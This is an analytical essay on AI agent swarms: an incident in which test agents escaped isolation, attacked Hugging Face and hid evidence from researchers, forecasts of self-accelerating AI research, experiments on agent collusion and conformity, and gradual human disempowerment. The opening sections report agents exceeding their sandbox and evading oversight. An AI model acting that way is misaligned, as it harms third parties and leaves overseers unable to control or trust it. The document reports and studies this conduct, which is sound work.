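In July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a task that nobody had assigned. OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills and had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they reached the internet. They set up an unauthorised message board and attacked the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Gusev and Bernal Neira quote OpenAI as calling these "dangerous actions that no human directed".

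Independent investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* reports that the 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages, or nearly 60 each. The agents formed teams without being told to, divided up the work and tried to hide evidence of their activity from researchers.

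Agents on Moltbook cooperated little even though they had a place to talk, whereas these agents had no authorised channel and created one. One likely reason for the difference is that these agents were mostly copies of the same software facing similar tests, so what one learned was useful to the rest. OpenAI had also trained some of its models to work with other agents.

In an investigation published in August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. If each copy has its own reason to learn about the scoring, 700 copies will pursue the same thing and benefit from pooling what they find, even if the group has no aim of its own.

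Some of the messages are harder to explain this way. Agents called themselves a "collective" and urged others to accept "permadeath", a gaming term for a character's permanent death, even if it meant failing at their own goals. According to Understanding AI, some did make sacrifices for the larger cause. An agent that gives up its own result to help the rest is better evidence of a group aim than 700 agents all seeking the same information.

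But about 500 agents on the board didn't join the attack. That fits poorly with safety researcher David Krueger's suggestion in the CBS report that a swarm, like a beehive, might be better viewed as "one single mind". It's unclear from the count alone whether those agents refused, never saw the plan or were doing something else.

### What case reports leave out

Developers choose which successes to announce. OpenAI's agents wrote about 300 billion tokens on all the problems in its September effort, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. The rest yielded the Euler result, but OpenAI announced no solution to another Millennium problem at the time. It released 706 more mathematical results in October, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of problems the agents attempted. Gusev and Bernal Neira avoided part of this difficulty by publishing their agents' output unedited.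 Reports of incidents have the opposite bias, because a swarm that completes its test without attacking a company doesn't make the news.

Incidents also lack control groups. Nobody ran the July test with the same models but no means of communication, so we can't tell from the 700 agents that attacked how much the message board contributed. One agent might have attempted the same attack alone, or the agents might have needed one another's discoveries to make progress.

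Most details of the mathematics run, including the number of agents and the amount of human guidance, come from OpenAI. It hadn't released the model, so outsiders couldn't repeat the run. They can inspect the Lean code, but its validity doesn't show how many agents wrote it. Brown's modest view of swarms isn't independent evidence either, since he gives most of the credit to the model, which is also an OpenAI product. The Hugging Face attack has more independent evidence, because the victim gave its own account and METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour from outside the company.

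## Models and forecasts of AI progress

Case reports describe what particular groups of agents did on particular problems. To predict what larger populations of better agents will do, forecasters need something to compare them with, and most choose a single person.

### One person as the yardstick

METR does this with its time horizon, since it rates each task by how long one skilled person needs for it. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* describes how regularly this measure grew. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the spring of 2026, the best model's 50 per cent time horizon doubled eight times, or about once every four and a half months. By then it stood at about 17 hours. METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable, and announced that it could no longer measure the horizon accurately.

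The Forecasting Research Institute also uses an individual standard when it asks its panel about AGI, requiring the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median estimate of an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' estimates imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

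Nobody is in the top tenth of every profession, so this standard requires broader expertise than any individual has. But the AI only has to beat one professional at a time. The dates come from a panel that has tended to underestimate AI progress, and they don't apply to the easier standard that Genewein and colleagues use, which is the median human.

ASI, by contrast, has to outperform tens of thousands of experts who work together for ten years. If 20,000 experts each work 2,000 hours a year, they put in 400 million hours over ten years, which is 25 million times a 16-hour horizon. The horizon would have to double about 25 times to reach 400 million hours. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that horizons were doubling roughly every four months, and at that rate 25 doublings would take a little over eight years.

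This arithmetic is not a forecast, because 400 million hours of work by many people is not one very long task. A person who works for 40 years puts in about 80,000 hours, so the experts' project would take 5,000 careers, and METR couldn't time a skilled human on it even in principle.

A project has a width, the number of people working in parallel, and a length, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates swarms of agents on tasks with many steps, where each step can start only after the steps it depends on are finished. A coordinator assigns new agents to whichever steps are ready. The experts' project is up to 20,000 people wide, but no chain of steps in it is longer than the 20,000 hours that one person works in ten years.

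If AI agents could coordinate as well as the experts, each agent would need a horizon of only 20,000 hours. That is about ten doublings above 16 hours, which would take three and a half years on the same trend. Assuming this level of coordination shortens the forecast by almost five years, but the time horizon doesn't measure coordination, and the Silo-Bench results are a reason to doubt that agents would coordinate this well.

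The starting point is uncertain too. One Useful Thing mentions studies suggesting a current horizon of at least 17 weeks of work, over five doublings above 16 hours. The trend also describes tasks that a model completes half the time, whereas an ASI has to succeed reliably.

### From computing power to numbers of AI workers

Another way to forecast what collectives of AI agents can do is to estimate how many of them the world's computers could run. Genewein and colleagues start with three trends from the past decade or longer. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year. Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance to about a third each year, which has the same effect as owning three times as many chips. Together these give

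1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". They call the estimate conservative, but stress that each factor is uncertain and that the errors compound.

A hardware budget that grew tenfold a year would be 10 billion times larger after ten years. For every copy of an AI that runs today, it could run more copies than there are people on Earth. Even if spending stopped growing, Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of a fixed piece of AI work to fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual decline, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, which one outsider priced at $22 million, would cost about $21 in ten years.

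Converting computing power into a number of AI workers assumes that the model doing the work stays the same. If people use newer models that each need a hundred times as much computing power, the same supply will run only a hundredth as many. Genewein and colleagues also point out that developers may use much of the new computing power for research, or for simulations that generate training data. The estimate is therefore a more reliable guide to how cheap today's abilities will become than to how many AI workers there will be.

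*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year and AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year. Its figure for AI is higher than DeepMind's mainly because it assumes that running a model of a given ability gets cheaper faster.

With growth rates so far apart, total research effort can change very suddenly. If AI does one ten-thousandth as much research as people do and grows 25-fold a year, it catches up in just under three years, but for most of that time it adds almost nothing to the total. One year after AI catches up, the total is 13 times as large as it was at that point. This calculation treats a unit of AI effort as equal to a unit of human effort, which only makes sense once AI can do every part of the job. It also leaves open how much faster science moves with 13 times the effort.

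### When research speeds itself up

Economists usually answer that question with a simple equation. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much AI work a given set of chips can do, and L the amount of research labour. Then

growth rate of A = θ · L^λ · A^(−β)

The constant θ sets the scale. λ is the parallelization exponent, so L^λ is the effective research effort. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. For example, with β = 0.4, keeping the same growth rate after A doubles takes 2⁰·⁴ ≈ 1.32 times as much effective effort.

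While people do the research, L depends on how many of them a company can hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed set of chips, L grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as good runs twice as many AI researchers. Substituting A for L gives

growth rate of A = θ′ · A^(λ − β)

where θ′ is another constant. If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, progress slows down. Progress therefore accelerates when λ/β exceeds 1.

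If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling of A takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, infinitely many doublings fit into just under four years, so the equation implies infinitely good software within that time. Real progress would reach some limit first. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before.

Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but their ratio leaves a trace in historical data. If both A and L have grown at steady rates, L^λ must have risen exactly as fast as A^β, which means that

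λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of L)

In Bloom's figures for computer chips, transistors grew 35 per cent a year and effective researchers about 7 per cent, a ratio of about 5. Ideas got harder to find, so β is above zero, but that isn't enough to rule out acceleration. Chip progress didn't accelerate because better chips don't produce more chip designers.

For AI software, the ratio can be above or below 1, depending on which reasonable measure of research labour is used. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If research input doubled each year, the ratio would be 1.6 and the loop would accelerate. But experiments need chips as well as researchers. If research input grew as fast as the computing used for the largest training runs, about fourfold a year, the ratio would be 0.8 and the loop would die away.

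### How much a million more researchers would add

The size of λ also matters because L may jump by a very large factor at once when AI takes over research, and λ determines how much of that jump turns into progress. With a million times as many researchers, effective effort rises 1,000-fold if λ is 0.5, but only about 16-fold if λ is 0.2.

The futurist Naam, in an October 2026 post on the effects of running many agents, compares the assumptions in two well-known models. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought illustrate their argument with a case in which twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assume that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to an exponent on research labour (λ) of 1.38. Toby Ord estimates a much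 lower λ for AI swarms.

| λ | Basis | Effort from 10 times as many researchers | Effort from a million times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.38 | Chan's assumption | 24 times | 190 million times |
| 1 | Eth and Davidson's illustration | 10 times | 1 million times |
| 0.7 | Ord's upper estimate | 5 times | 16,000 times |
| 0.5 | Ord's lower estimate | 3.2 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.2 | A low value, for comparison | 1.6 times | 16 times |

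A value above 1 requires researchers to help each other more than they get in each other's way. That may happen when a second researcher brings a missing skill, but it's hard to believe it would happen with the millionth copy of the same model.

Ord's calculation, as Clark (2026) describes it in *Import AI 475*, starts from a swarm of four agents that needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and because they worked at the same time, they could in theory finish in half the time. Four agents thus gave a twofold speedup, and 4⁰·⁵ = 2, so λ is about 0.5.

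According to Understanding AI, Ord found that this range was very close to economists' estimates for human teams. If λ is the same for AI as for people, the ratio from the historical data also applies to automated research. Ord wrote that he had hoped to find a much lower λ, which would have made an explosion less likely.

But an estimate from one kind of task may not apply to another. Anthropic reports that simple swarms of agents already do well on problems with many independent parts, such as searching software for security flaws, but that its agents struggle when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. A research programme probably falls between these two cases.

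#### A ceiling on parallel work

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell objects to the form of the equation because, with any fixed λ above zero, a large enough L makes progress arbitrarily fast. He gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

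He therefore adds a quantity he calls parallelization technology, which covers everything that lets people or agents divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. Effective research input is the smaller of the available labour and the amount this technology can absorb. If today's tools can keep only 10,000 AI researchers usefully busy, a million will achieve no more than 10,000 would until the tools improve.

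Progress then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research labour, the usual model still holds. If it rises more slowly than labour but faster than the technology, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

Trammell thinks an explosion is still probable after automation, and expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records instantly. But his argument weakens any forecast that relies only on the ratio of past growth rates, because that ratio comes from a period when researchers were scarce and forecasters can't use it to find the ceiling. He proposes giving ever larger groups of agents one well-defined problem, such as training a small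 language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would separate the limits of teamwork from the growing difficulty of the field.

### Naam's case against very large swarms

Naam thinks that more agents make AI faster at solving many problems but do much less to help it solve harder ones, which he considers more important. He interprets the best evidence from larger teams as showing that returns are logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in agents adding the same gain, or worse, with the gain shrinking each time. His charts compare the experimental results with the explosion models' assumptions at 100 agents, then extrapolate both to a billion.

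Logarithmic returns would be too weak to sustain the loop. Suppose research effort starts at 10 units and gains one unit each time the number of AI researchers doubles, while the effort needed to maintain the pace rises by 10 per cent each time software quality doubles. After ten doublings of each, research effort has reached 20 units but about 26 are needed, and the gap keeps growing.

But a logarithmic curve on a benchmark doesn't imply that research effort also grows logarithmically with the number of agents. Suppose a single agent gains 5 points on a test for every tenfold increase in the tokens it uses, and that λ is 0.5. Ten agents then match one agent using 3.2 times the tokens and gain 2.5 points, a hundred gain 5 points and a billion gain 22.5. The score grows logarithmically with the number of agents, while effective effort grows as the square root of that number. Ord's estimate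 and Naam's curves could therefore both be right. Which matters more depends on whether progress in AI comes from many ordinary improvements or from a few very hard ideas, and Naam expects a self-sustaining loop to need the hard ideas.

Extrapolating from 100 agents to a billion is a more serious weakness. The curves 1 + 0.5 log₁₀ n and n⁰·¹⁵, where n is the number of agents, give 1.50 and 1.41 at ten agents, and both give 2.0 at a hundred. Few experiments on AI agents are precise enough to distinguish them over that range. At a billion agents, the first gives 5.5 and the second 22. A third curve that levelled off at 2 would also fit the data for up to a hundred agents. These data can't establish which curve is right, and they can't support the optimistic models, whose assumptions about λ also lie far outside anything researchers have tested.

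#### What newer experiments add

The results for Claude Opus 5.5 fit Naam's view well, since most of the improvement came with the first ten agents. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and Berkeley, fits it less well. It compared agents that could write to a shared directory with the same number of agents working separately. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, a communicating team matched the success rate of at least four times as many independent agents, and the advantage grew with team size.

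The teams also did better on two open-ended problems. On a puzzle about packing irregular shapes, four communicating agents scored 0.922, while the best of four separate agents scored 0.893 and the previous record was 0.894. In the other, the agents had to shrink a program that recognises handwritten digits without making it inaccurate. The team got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four separate agents and 2,461 for the best human solution.

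These results suggest that the curve depends on how agents work together, so measurements of agents that don't share their discoveries may understate what a swarm can do. They don't show that the advantage keeps growing in much larger groups. Even as a team, the model in the ARC-AGI-3 test solved at most 8 per cent of the tasks in the reported chart. Park and colleagues also found that separate agents may do better when computing is limited or when nobody can measure progress clearly. Much basic research meets the second condition.

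Naam also uses evidence from inside OpenAI, where staff used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Taken at face value, these figures imply an exponent of about 0.1. However, the extra tokens may have gone into code, analysis or larger experiments, and the supply of chips may have limited the number of experiments. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about λ, though it is good evidence that activity is a poor measure of research.

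In an earlier post, *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. His data do support the narrower conclusion that, on most tasks tried so far, a few dozen of today's agents achieve most of what a larger group would, and adding more mainly saves time.

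A swarm may matter even if it only saves time. Understanding AI points out that a swarm that runs AI experiments faster will make the next model smarter, even though the swarm itself won't get any smarter. Noam Brown doesn't expect such swarms to speed up AI research a hundredfold any time soon, but he doesn't rule out a threefold speedup.

#### Whether the speed-up has begun

Others have looked for evidence of the loop in the record of AI progress. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes the disagreement. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress requires more resources than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. As with chips, though, this evidence shows only that β is above zero.

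METR, by contrast, examined Anthropic's internal records. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of an acceleration that began in late 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, the loop is already operating, with people still part of it. But METR relied on Anthropic's own index of AI capability and on data that outsiders can't see. The current acceleration also doesn't establish that λ/β is above 1, since the first tools to automate part of a job can cause a one-time speedup without causing continued acceleration.

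The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to progress in AI research as it has in mathematics, where models went from failing at simple addition to solving a Millennium problem in about three years. Progress in mathematics has remained fast. In late November 2026, the newsletter *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, with a proof in Lean that Anthropic later cut from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof is correct, it counts against the view that current methods can't solve the hardest problems. It is evidence for the value of using many agents only if many took part. Mathematicians can also check a proof without waiting for a training run to finish, a wait that slows much of AI research.

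### Chollet and Hanson against Yudkowsky

The dispute about swarms repeats part of an older one about where intelligence is located. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a human brain can do very little on its own. He attributed most human abilities to language, tools, books and institutions, so he regarded civilization, not the brain, as the system that solves problems. In his view, a single machine with a better brain would still depend on the rest of civilization.

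Chollet added that civilization already improves itself. Scientists build instruments and computers that help later scientists, yet in his view science advances at a roughly steady pace because each step takes more people and money than the last. He expected AI to become part of this process rather than be an exception to it. In terms of the research model, he thinks civilization has had a closed loop for centuries and that its λ/β is no higher than 1.

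The claim of steady progress is open to doubt. Kremer estimates that population growth sped up over thousands of years until the 1960s. This looks more like a feedback loop with a ratio above 1 that later reached a different limit, when people chose to have fewer children.

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky pointed to chimpanzees, which share most of our biology but could not build a civilization even if they grew up in ours. He concluded that a fairly small change in brains made an enormous difference, and that civilization is a result of that change as well as an aid to thought. He also argued that the loop of human self-improvement was never closed, because scientists could improve their tools but not the design of their own brains. An AI that could rewrite its own software would be able to improve its own design too.

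The economist Robin Hanson had made a related case against Yudkowsky in a 2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson expected AI to speed up economic growth, perhaps until the economy doubled every few weeks or months. He thought the economy would speed up as a whole, because growth comes from many innovations that firms copy, buy and combine. To pull ahead of everyone else, one project in a basement would have to out-invent them all combined. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into the design of minds might let one project do that.

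In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself, and within days it surpassed everything people had learned about the game. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. Hanson replied that Go is a narrow task and that a general system might need far more accumulated knowledge.

Events since then support parts of both views. Language models learned most of what they know from text that civilization had already written, as Chollet and Hanson would expect. Leads have also been short. One Useful Thing counts twenty models that have held first place since GPT-4, and 180 that are now better than GPT-4 was at its release, nineteen of which can run on a modern smartphone. Knowledge of how to build AI has clearly spread. But all twenty leaders came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and OpenAI made its mathematical discoveries with an unreleased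 model. If AI research came to depend on such internal models, rivals might no longer catch up fast enough to keep the leader's advantage small.

Hanson's argument is also more about who gets ahead than about how fast the whole system progresses. Many companies that copy from one another could still collectively have a λ/β above 1.

### A plural intelligence explosion

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas predict that the coming explosion will take the form of a growing society of people and AI agents, rather than a single mind that improves itself. This society would include eight billion people and hundreds of billions, eventually trillions, of agents. They would form and leave many mixed groups, in which one person might direct a team of agents or one agent might serve many people. The paper compares the society's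 growth to that of a city.

An agent with a hard problem can copy itself, give each copy a part of the problem and a point of view, and combine their answers. A copy that meets a difficult subproblem can set up a smaller group of its own, which dissolves when the work is done. In Trammell's terms, this is a proposal for parallelization technology. Its value depends on how often hard problems divide in this way, and crafting in Minecraft did not.

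Krier shares this general view. In notes on the blog Marginal Revolution, he writes that most innovations come from cooperation and competition rather than from a lone genius, and that no model has unlimited memory or free computing power. He adds that smarter agents are still better, which is consistent with a plural account. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) go further and expect deep breakthroughs to come from groups of agents with different ways of thinking, not from single superintelligent agents. They rely partly on formal results about diverse groups, and the dispute over Hong and Page's theorem shows how much such results depend on their assumptions.

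Copies of one model are a poor source of that diversity. Trammell suggests that a hundred copies of Einstein might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because neural networks can be retrained much more freely than people can.

The network scientist Petter Holme raises a different objection in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026). Groups sometimes solve problems that no individual could, but they also make mistakes that their members would have avoided alone, and he sees the public debate about AI as a daily example. The success of some human groups doesn't show that billions of sociable agents will be intelligent together. Moltbook, which Evans and his co-authors offer as an early glimpse of the future, is closer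 to what Holme expects, since almost nobody on it answered anyone else.

If a city's output grows as the 1.15th power of its population, a city a thousand times as large produces 2.8 times as much per person. With a λ of 0.5, a thousand times as many agents on one research problem produce about a thirtieth as much each. The figures differ because residents of a large city work on millions of different things and benefit from meeting each other, while λ describes the effect of adding people to the same field. A society of agents might therefore be far more productive across a whole economy than on any one problem, including improving AI.

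It is also unclear how much the plural and singular accounts disagree. Genewein and colleagues describe two forms a society of ASIs might take: a huge collective of nearly identical agents that share everything they learn, and a market of very different specialists. An outside observer might call the first a single mind and the second a civilization, although both contain many agents. A better test is whether agents with different training and information keep outperforming an equal number of copies of the best model. If they don't, the future could contain trillions of agents but little of the diversity that Evans and his co-authors think intelligence needs.

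The paper also concludes that people who worry about a single runaway mind are trying to prevent "a technology that may never exist". That would be reassuring only if an intelligence explosion involving many agents were slower or easier to interrupt. The argument doesn't show that it would be, and software agents can copy themselves in seconds, while a city needs decades to double.

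## How a collective can pursue aims its members do not share

A voting rule can lead a group to a decision that doesn't match its members' views, as when a court reaches a verdict that most of its judges reject. Incentives, conventions and competition can have the same effect, even among AI agents that each do exactly what their owners asked.

### Ten agents and a shared resource

A commons is a resource that many can use and nobody controls. Suppose ten agents share one, and each can either take from it or leave it alone. Taking gives an agent 1 but does damage that reduces every agent's payoff by 0.2, including its own. An agent therefore gains 0.8 by taking, whatever the others do. But if all ten take, each gains 1 and loses 10 × 0.2 = 2, so each ends at −1, when all would have had 0 by leaving the resource alone.

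If each agent has a different owner who asked for as much income as possible, each has followed its instructions correctly. But if one person owned all ten, an agent that served this owner would leave the resource alone, because each time an agent takes from it, the owner earns 1 and loses 2.

An agent can do better by holding back if the same agents meet repeatedly. Suppose that once any agent takes, all ten take in every later round. The first agent to take gains 0.8 once and then loses 1 in each round after that, so an agent that plans ahead has a reason not to start.

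Language models have often failed to plan far enough ahead to preserve a shared resource. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues gave five copies of a model a simulated lake with 100 tons of fish. The fish that remained each month doubled, up to 100 tons, so each copy could take 10 tons a month indefinitely. Most models emptied the lake. Across this and two similar tasks, even the best model kept the resource going for a full year in fewer than 54 per cent of runs.

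Jørgensen and colleagues cite this work as an example of how competitive pressure may lead individually rational agents to exhaust a shared resource. The agents in this work may instead have planned poorly, since even a selfish agent does better by taking 10 tons twelve times than by taking 20 tons once.

But better planning wouldn't remove a real conflict of interest. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested newer models on a public goods game. Players pay into a pot, which the game enlarges and divides equally, so everyone gains if all pay, but each gains more by letting the others pay. Some ordinary language models cooperated consistently, while models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, struggled to. These models are now old too, and the agents had no real money at stake. Still, the result counts against the idea that more capable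 agents will automatically cooperate.

### High prices without an agreement

Repeated meetings can also help agents cooperate at other people's expense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated competing sellers that used learning programs to set their prices. The programs couldn't send messages, and nobody told them to keep prices high. By trial and error they learned to charge well above the competitive price, and they typically gained 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. If a seller would earn a profit of 10 under competition and 20 in a cartel, it would earn 17 to 19 using such a program.

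When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut too, and both prices then gradually climbed back. This retaliation made undercutting unprofitable. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to retaliate, and few real sellers could run that many.

Language models may not need so much practice. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that sellers run by GPT-4 quickly reached high prices, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high.

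Stephanie Assad and colleagues also found evidence in a real market when they studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both adopted the software. The researchers inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in pricing, and they couldn't inspect the programs, so they couldn't show exactly how the margins rose. Even so, the study is better evidence than any simulation for the claim that programs can raise prices together without an agreement. Each program may have served its station's owner well, but drivers paid more.

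### Conventions that no member preferred

A group can also settle on something that none of its members had a reason to prefer. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) put 24 copies of a language model into a naming game. The copies met in random pairs, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy remembered only its last five meetings, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group.

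The whole group still settled on one letter. With three of the four models tested, this took about 15 rounds, and groups of 200 also reached agreement. Some letters won far more often than others, even with models that showed no preference when they had no memory of earlier meetings.

A simpler version with only two letters, Q and M, shows where the bias came from. Copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first meeting, which is indistinguishable from chance, and 56 per cent of the time by their third. An agent that had played M and then Q, and had met the opposite letter both times, chose M next 85 per cent of the time, whereas an agent that had played Q and then M, and had also met the opposite letter both times, chose Q next only 45 per cent of the time.

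Individuals therefore had some bias in how they reacted to experience, which a test of their first choice couldn't detect. A tester could have found it in a single agent by supplying invented histories, but would have needed to know which histories to try.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the losing letter, to see how many it would take to change an established convention. It took between 2 per cent and 67 per cent of the group, depending on the model and the letter. The lowest figure amounts to a single agent in a group of 48. These figures may not hold for much larger groups. *Indirect tipping*, a paper from September 2026, reports that the required share varies with population size and levels off only above a certain size.

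#### When agents follow the majority

A convention about letters is harmless. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested social and political opinions instead. They told each of 50 copies of a model which of two opinions the others held, and asked which one it supported. With nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted almost all the results:

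P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

P is the chance that an agent picks the first opinion. The balance of opinion, m, runs from −1 when everyone holds the second opinion to 1 when everyone holds the first. β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own leaning. The function tanh converts any number to a value between −1 and 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1, a slight leaning towards the first opinion. In an evenly divided group, an agent picks that opinion 60 per cent of the time. If only one agent in ten holds it, m is −0.8 and the chance falls to 6 per cent, so the minority shrinks further. The group then stays with the second opinion, which it would probably not have reached from an even start. If h is 0.3 with the same one-in-ten minority, the chance is 12 per cent, so the minority grows and the group eventually returns to the first opinion.

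Groups of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, could get stuck in this way on more than 60 per cent of the pairs, and groups of a ChatGPT model on about 30 per cent. Groups do not get stuck when each agent's own preference is strong enough. For example, Gemma agents choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always came back to renewables.

The researchers also added agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. Adding 35 to a group of 50 permanently reversed its view on whether to classify people by self-identified gender or biological sex. Even adding 225 did not permanently reverse a group's view on energy. The 35 agents made up 41 per cent of the enlarged group, although De Marzo and colleagues describe the numbers needed to tip a group as small.

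In this work, a "misaligned" group is one that holds the opposite opinion to the one it reaches from an even start, whether or not that opinion is harmful. The agents had no memory and exchanged no arguments, and every group consisted of copies of one model. Still, the experiments show that testing an agent alone may not predict what a group of its copies will do.

### When institutions stop needing people

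Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They use "alignment" to mean how well any system, including an economy or a state, gives people what they want. They think that economies, states and cultures do this fairly well now, but that nothing guarantees they will continue to.

People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking and boycotting companies. The systems also depend on people's work. About 60 per cent of US national output goes to labour, and consumer spending, much of it from wages, makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. A café serves its customers because they have money, and most of them have money because someone needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest this dependence may do more than elections to keep institutions responsive.

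If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, organisations depend on them less. Companies that insist on human oversight then lose business to those that don't, and states that rely on human officials and soldiers fall behind rivals. Competition therefore favours organisations that replace people, even if nobody chooses that outcome and no AI seeks power.

AI would also be better at exploiting incentives that already harm people, such as the profit in making entertainment addictive. Each system could then make the others worse, as when a company spends its profits on lobbying for weaker laws. Trying to repair one system may put more strain on another. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost their wages, people become more dependent on a state that has less need of them.

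In the final step, people can no longer command resources or influence decisions. Suppose people's spending directs 70 of an economy's 100 units of output. If output grows to 1,000 and they direct 140, they are twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 70 to 14 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some of those people can't afford necessities, even though the economy is booming.

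*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that the process could begin with human–AI teams. Some people may let an assistant shape their work in ways that don't reflect human values. If these people outcompete those who work alone, more of the economy's important work will drift away from human values before any AI competes with people on its own.

The full sequence is conjecture, since no society has yet replaced most human work. But history offers some evidence about its central premise, that institutions answer to people because the institutions need them.

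### What has kept states and companies answerable

Rentier states get most of their money, often from oil, without taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as evidence that governments become less responsive when they need their people less. The evidence is contested. In a 2011 study that followed countries over long periods, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, so a state with strong institutions may keep them after it stops needing its citizens' taxes.

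States also need people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite security unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Two years earlier, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the government replaced him and sent the army in. Refusal restrains a state only if enough people refuse at once. In a force of copies of one AI model, the copies would probably all obey or all refuse, so whether the force obeyed would depend more on the model's training than on any officer's conscience.

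The tobacco industry shows both the value and the weakness of employees as a check on companies. In 1954 the main American cigarette makers publicly promised to cooperate with health authorities, but they disputed the link between smoking and cancer for decades. Thousands of employees took part or kept quiet. Then Merrell Williams, a paralegal, copied internal documents that reached the public in 1994, and Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research, testified about what one company knew. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion.

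| Restraint | How it depends on people | What AI workers could change |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Governments need people to earn money | Revenue could come from AI profits |
| Refusing orders | Soldiers and officials can say no | Training would decide which orders AI refuses |
| Strikes | Employers can't easily replace staff | Employers could replace them with copies |
| Leaks | Employees see wrongdoing and report it | Fewer people would see it |
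| Elections and courts | Officials carry out votes and judgments | The rules could survive while AI did the work |

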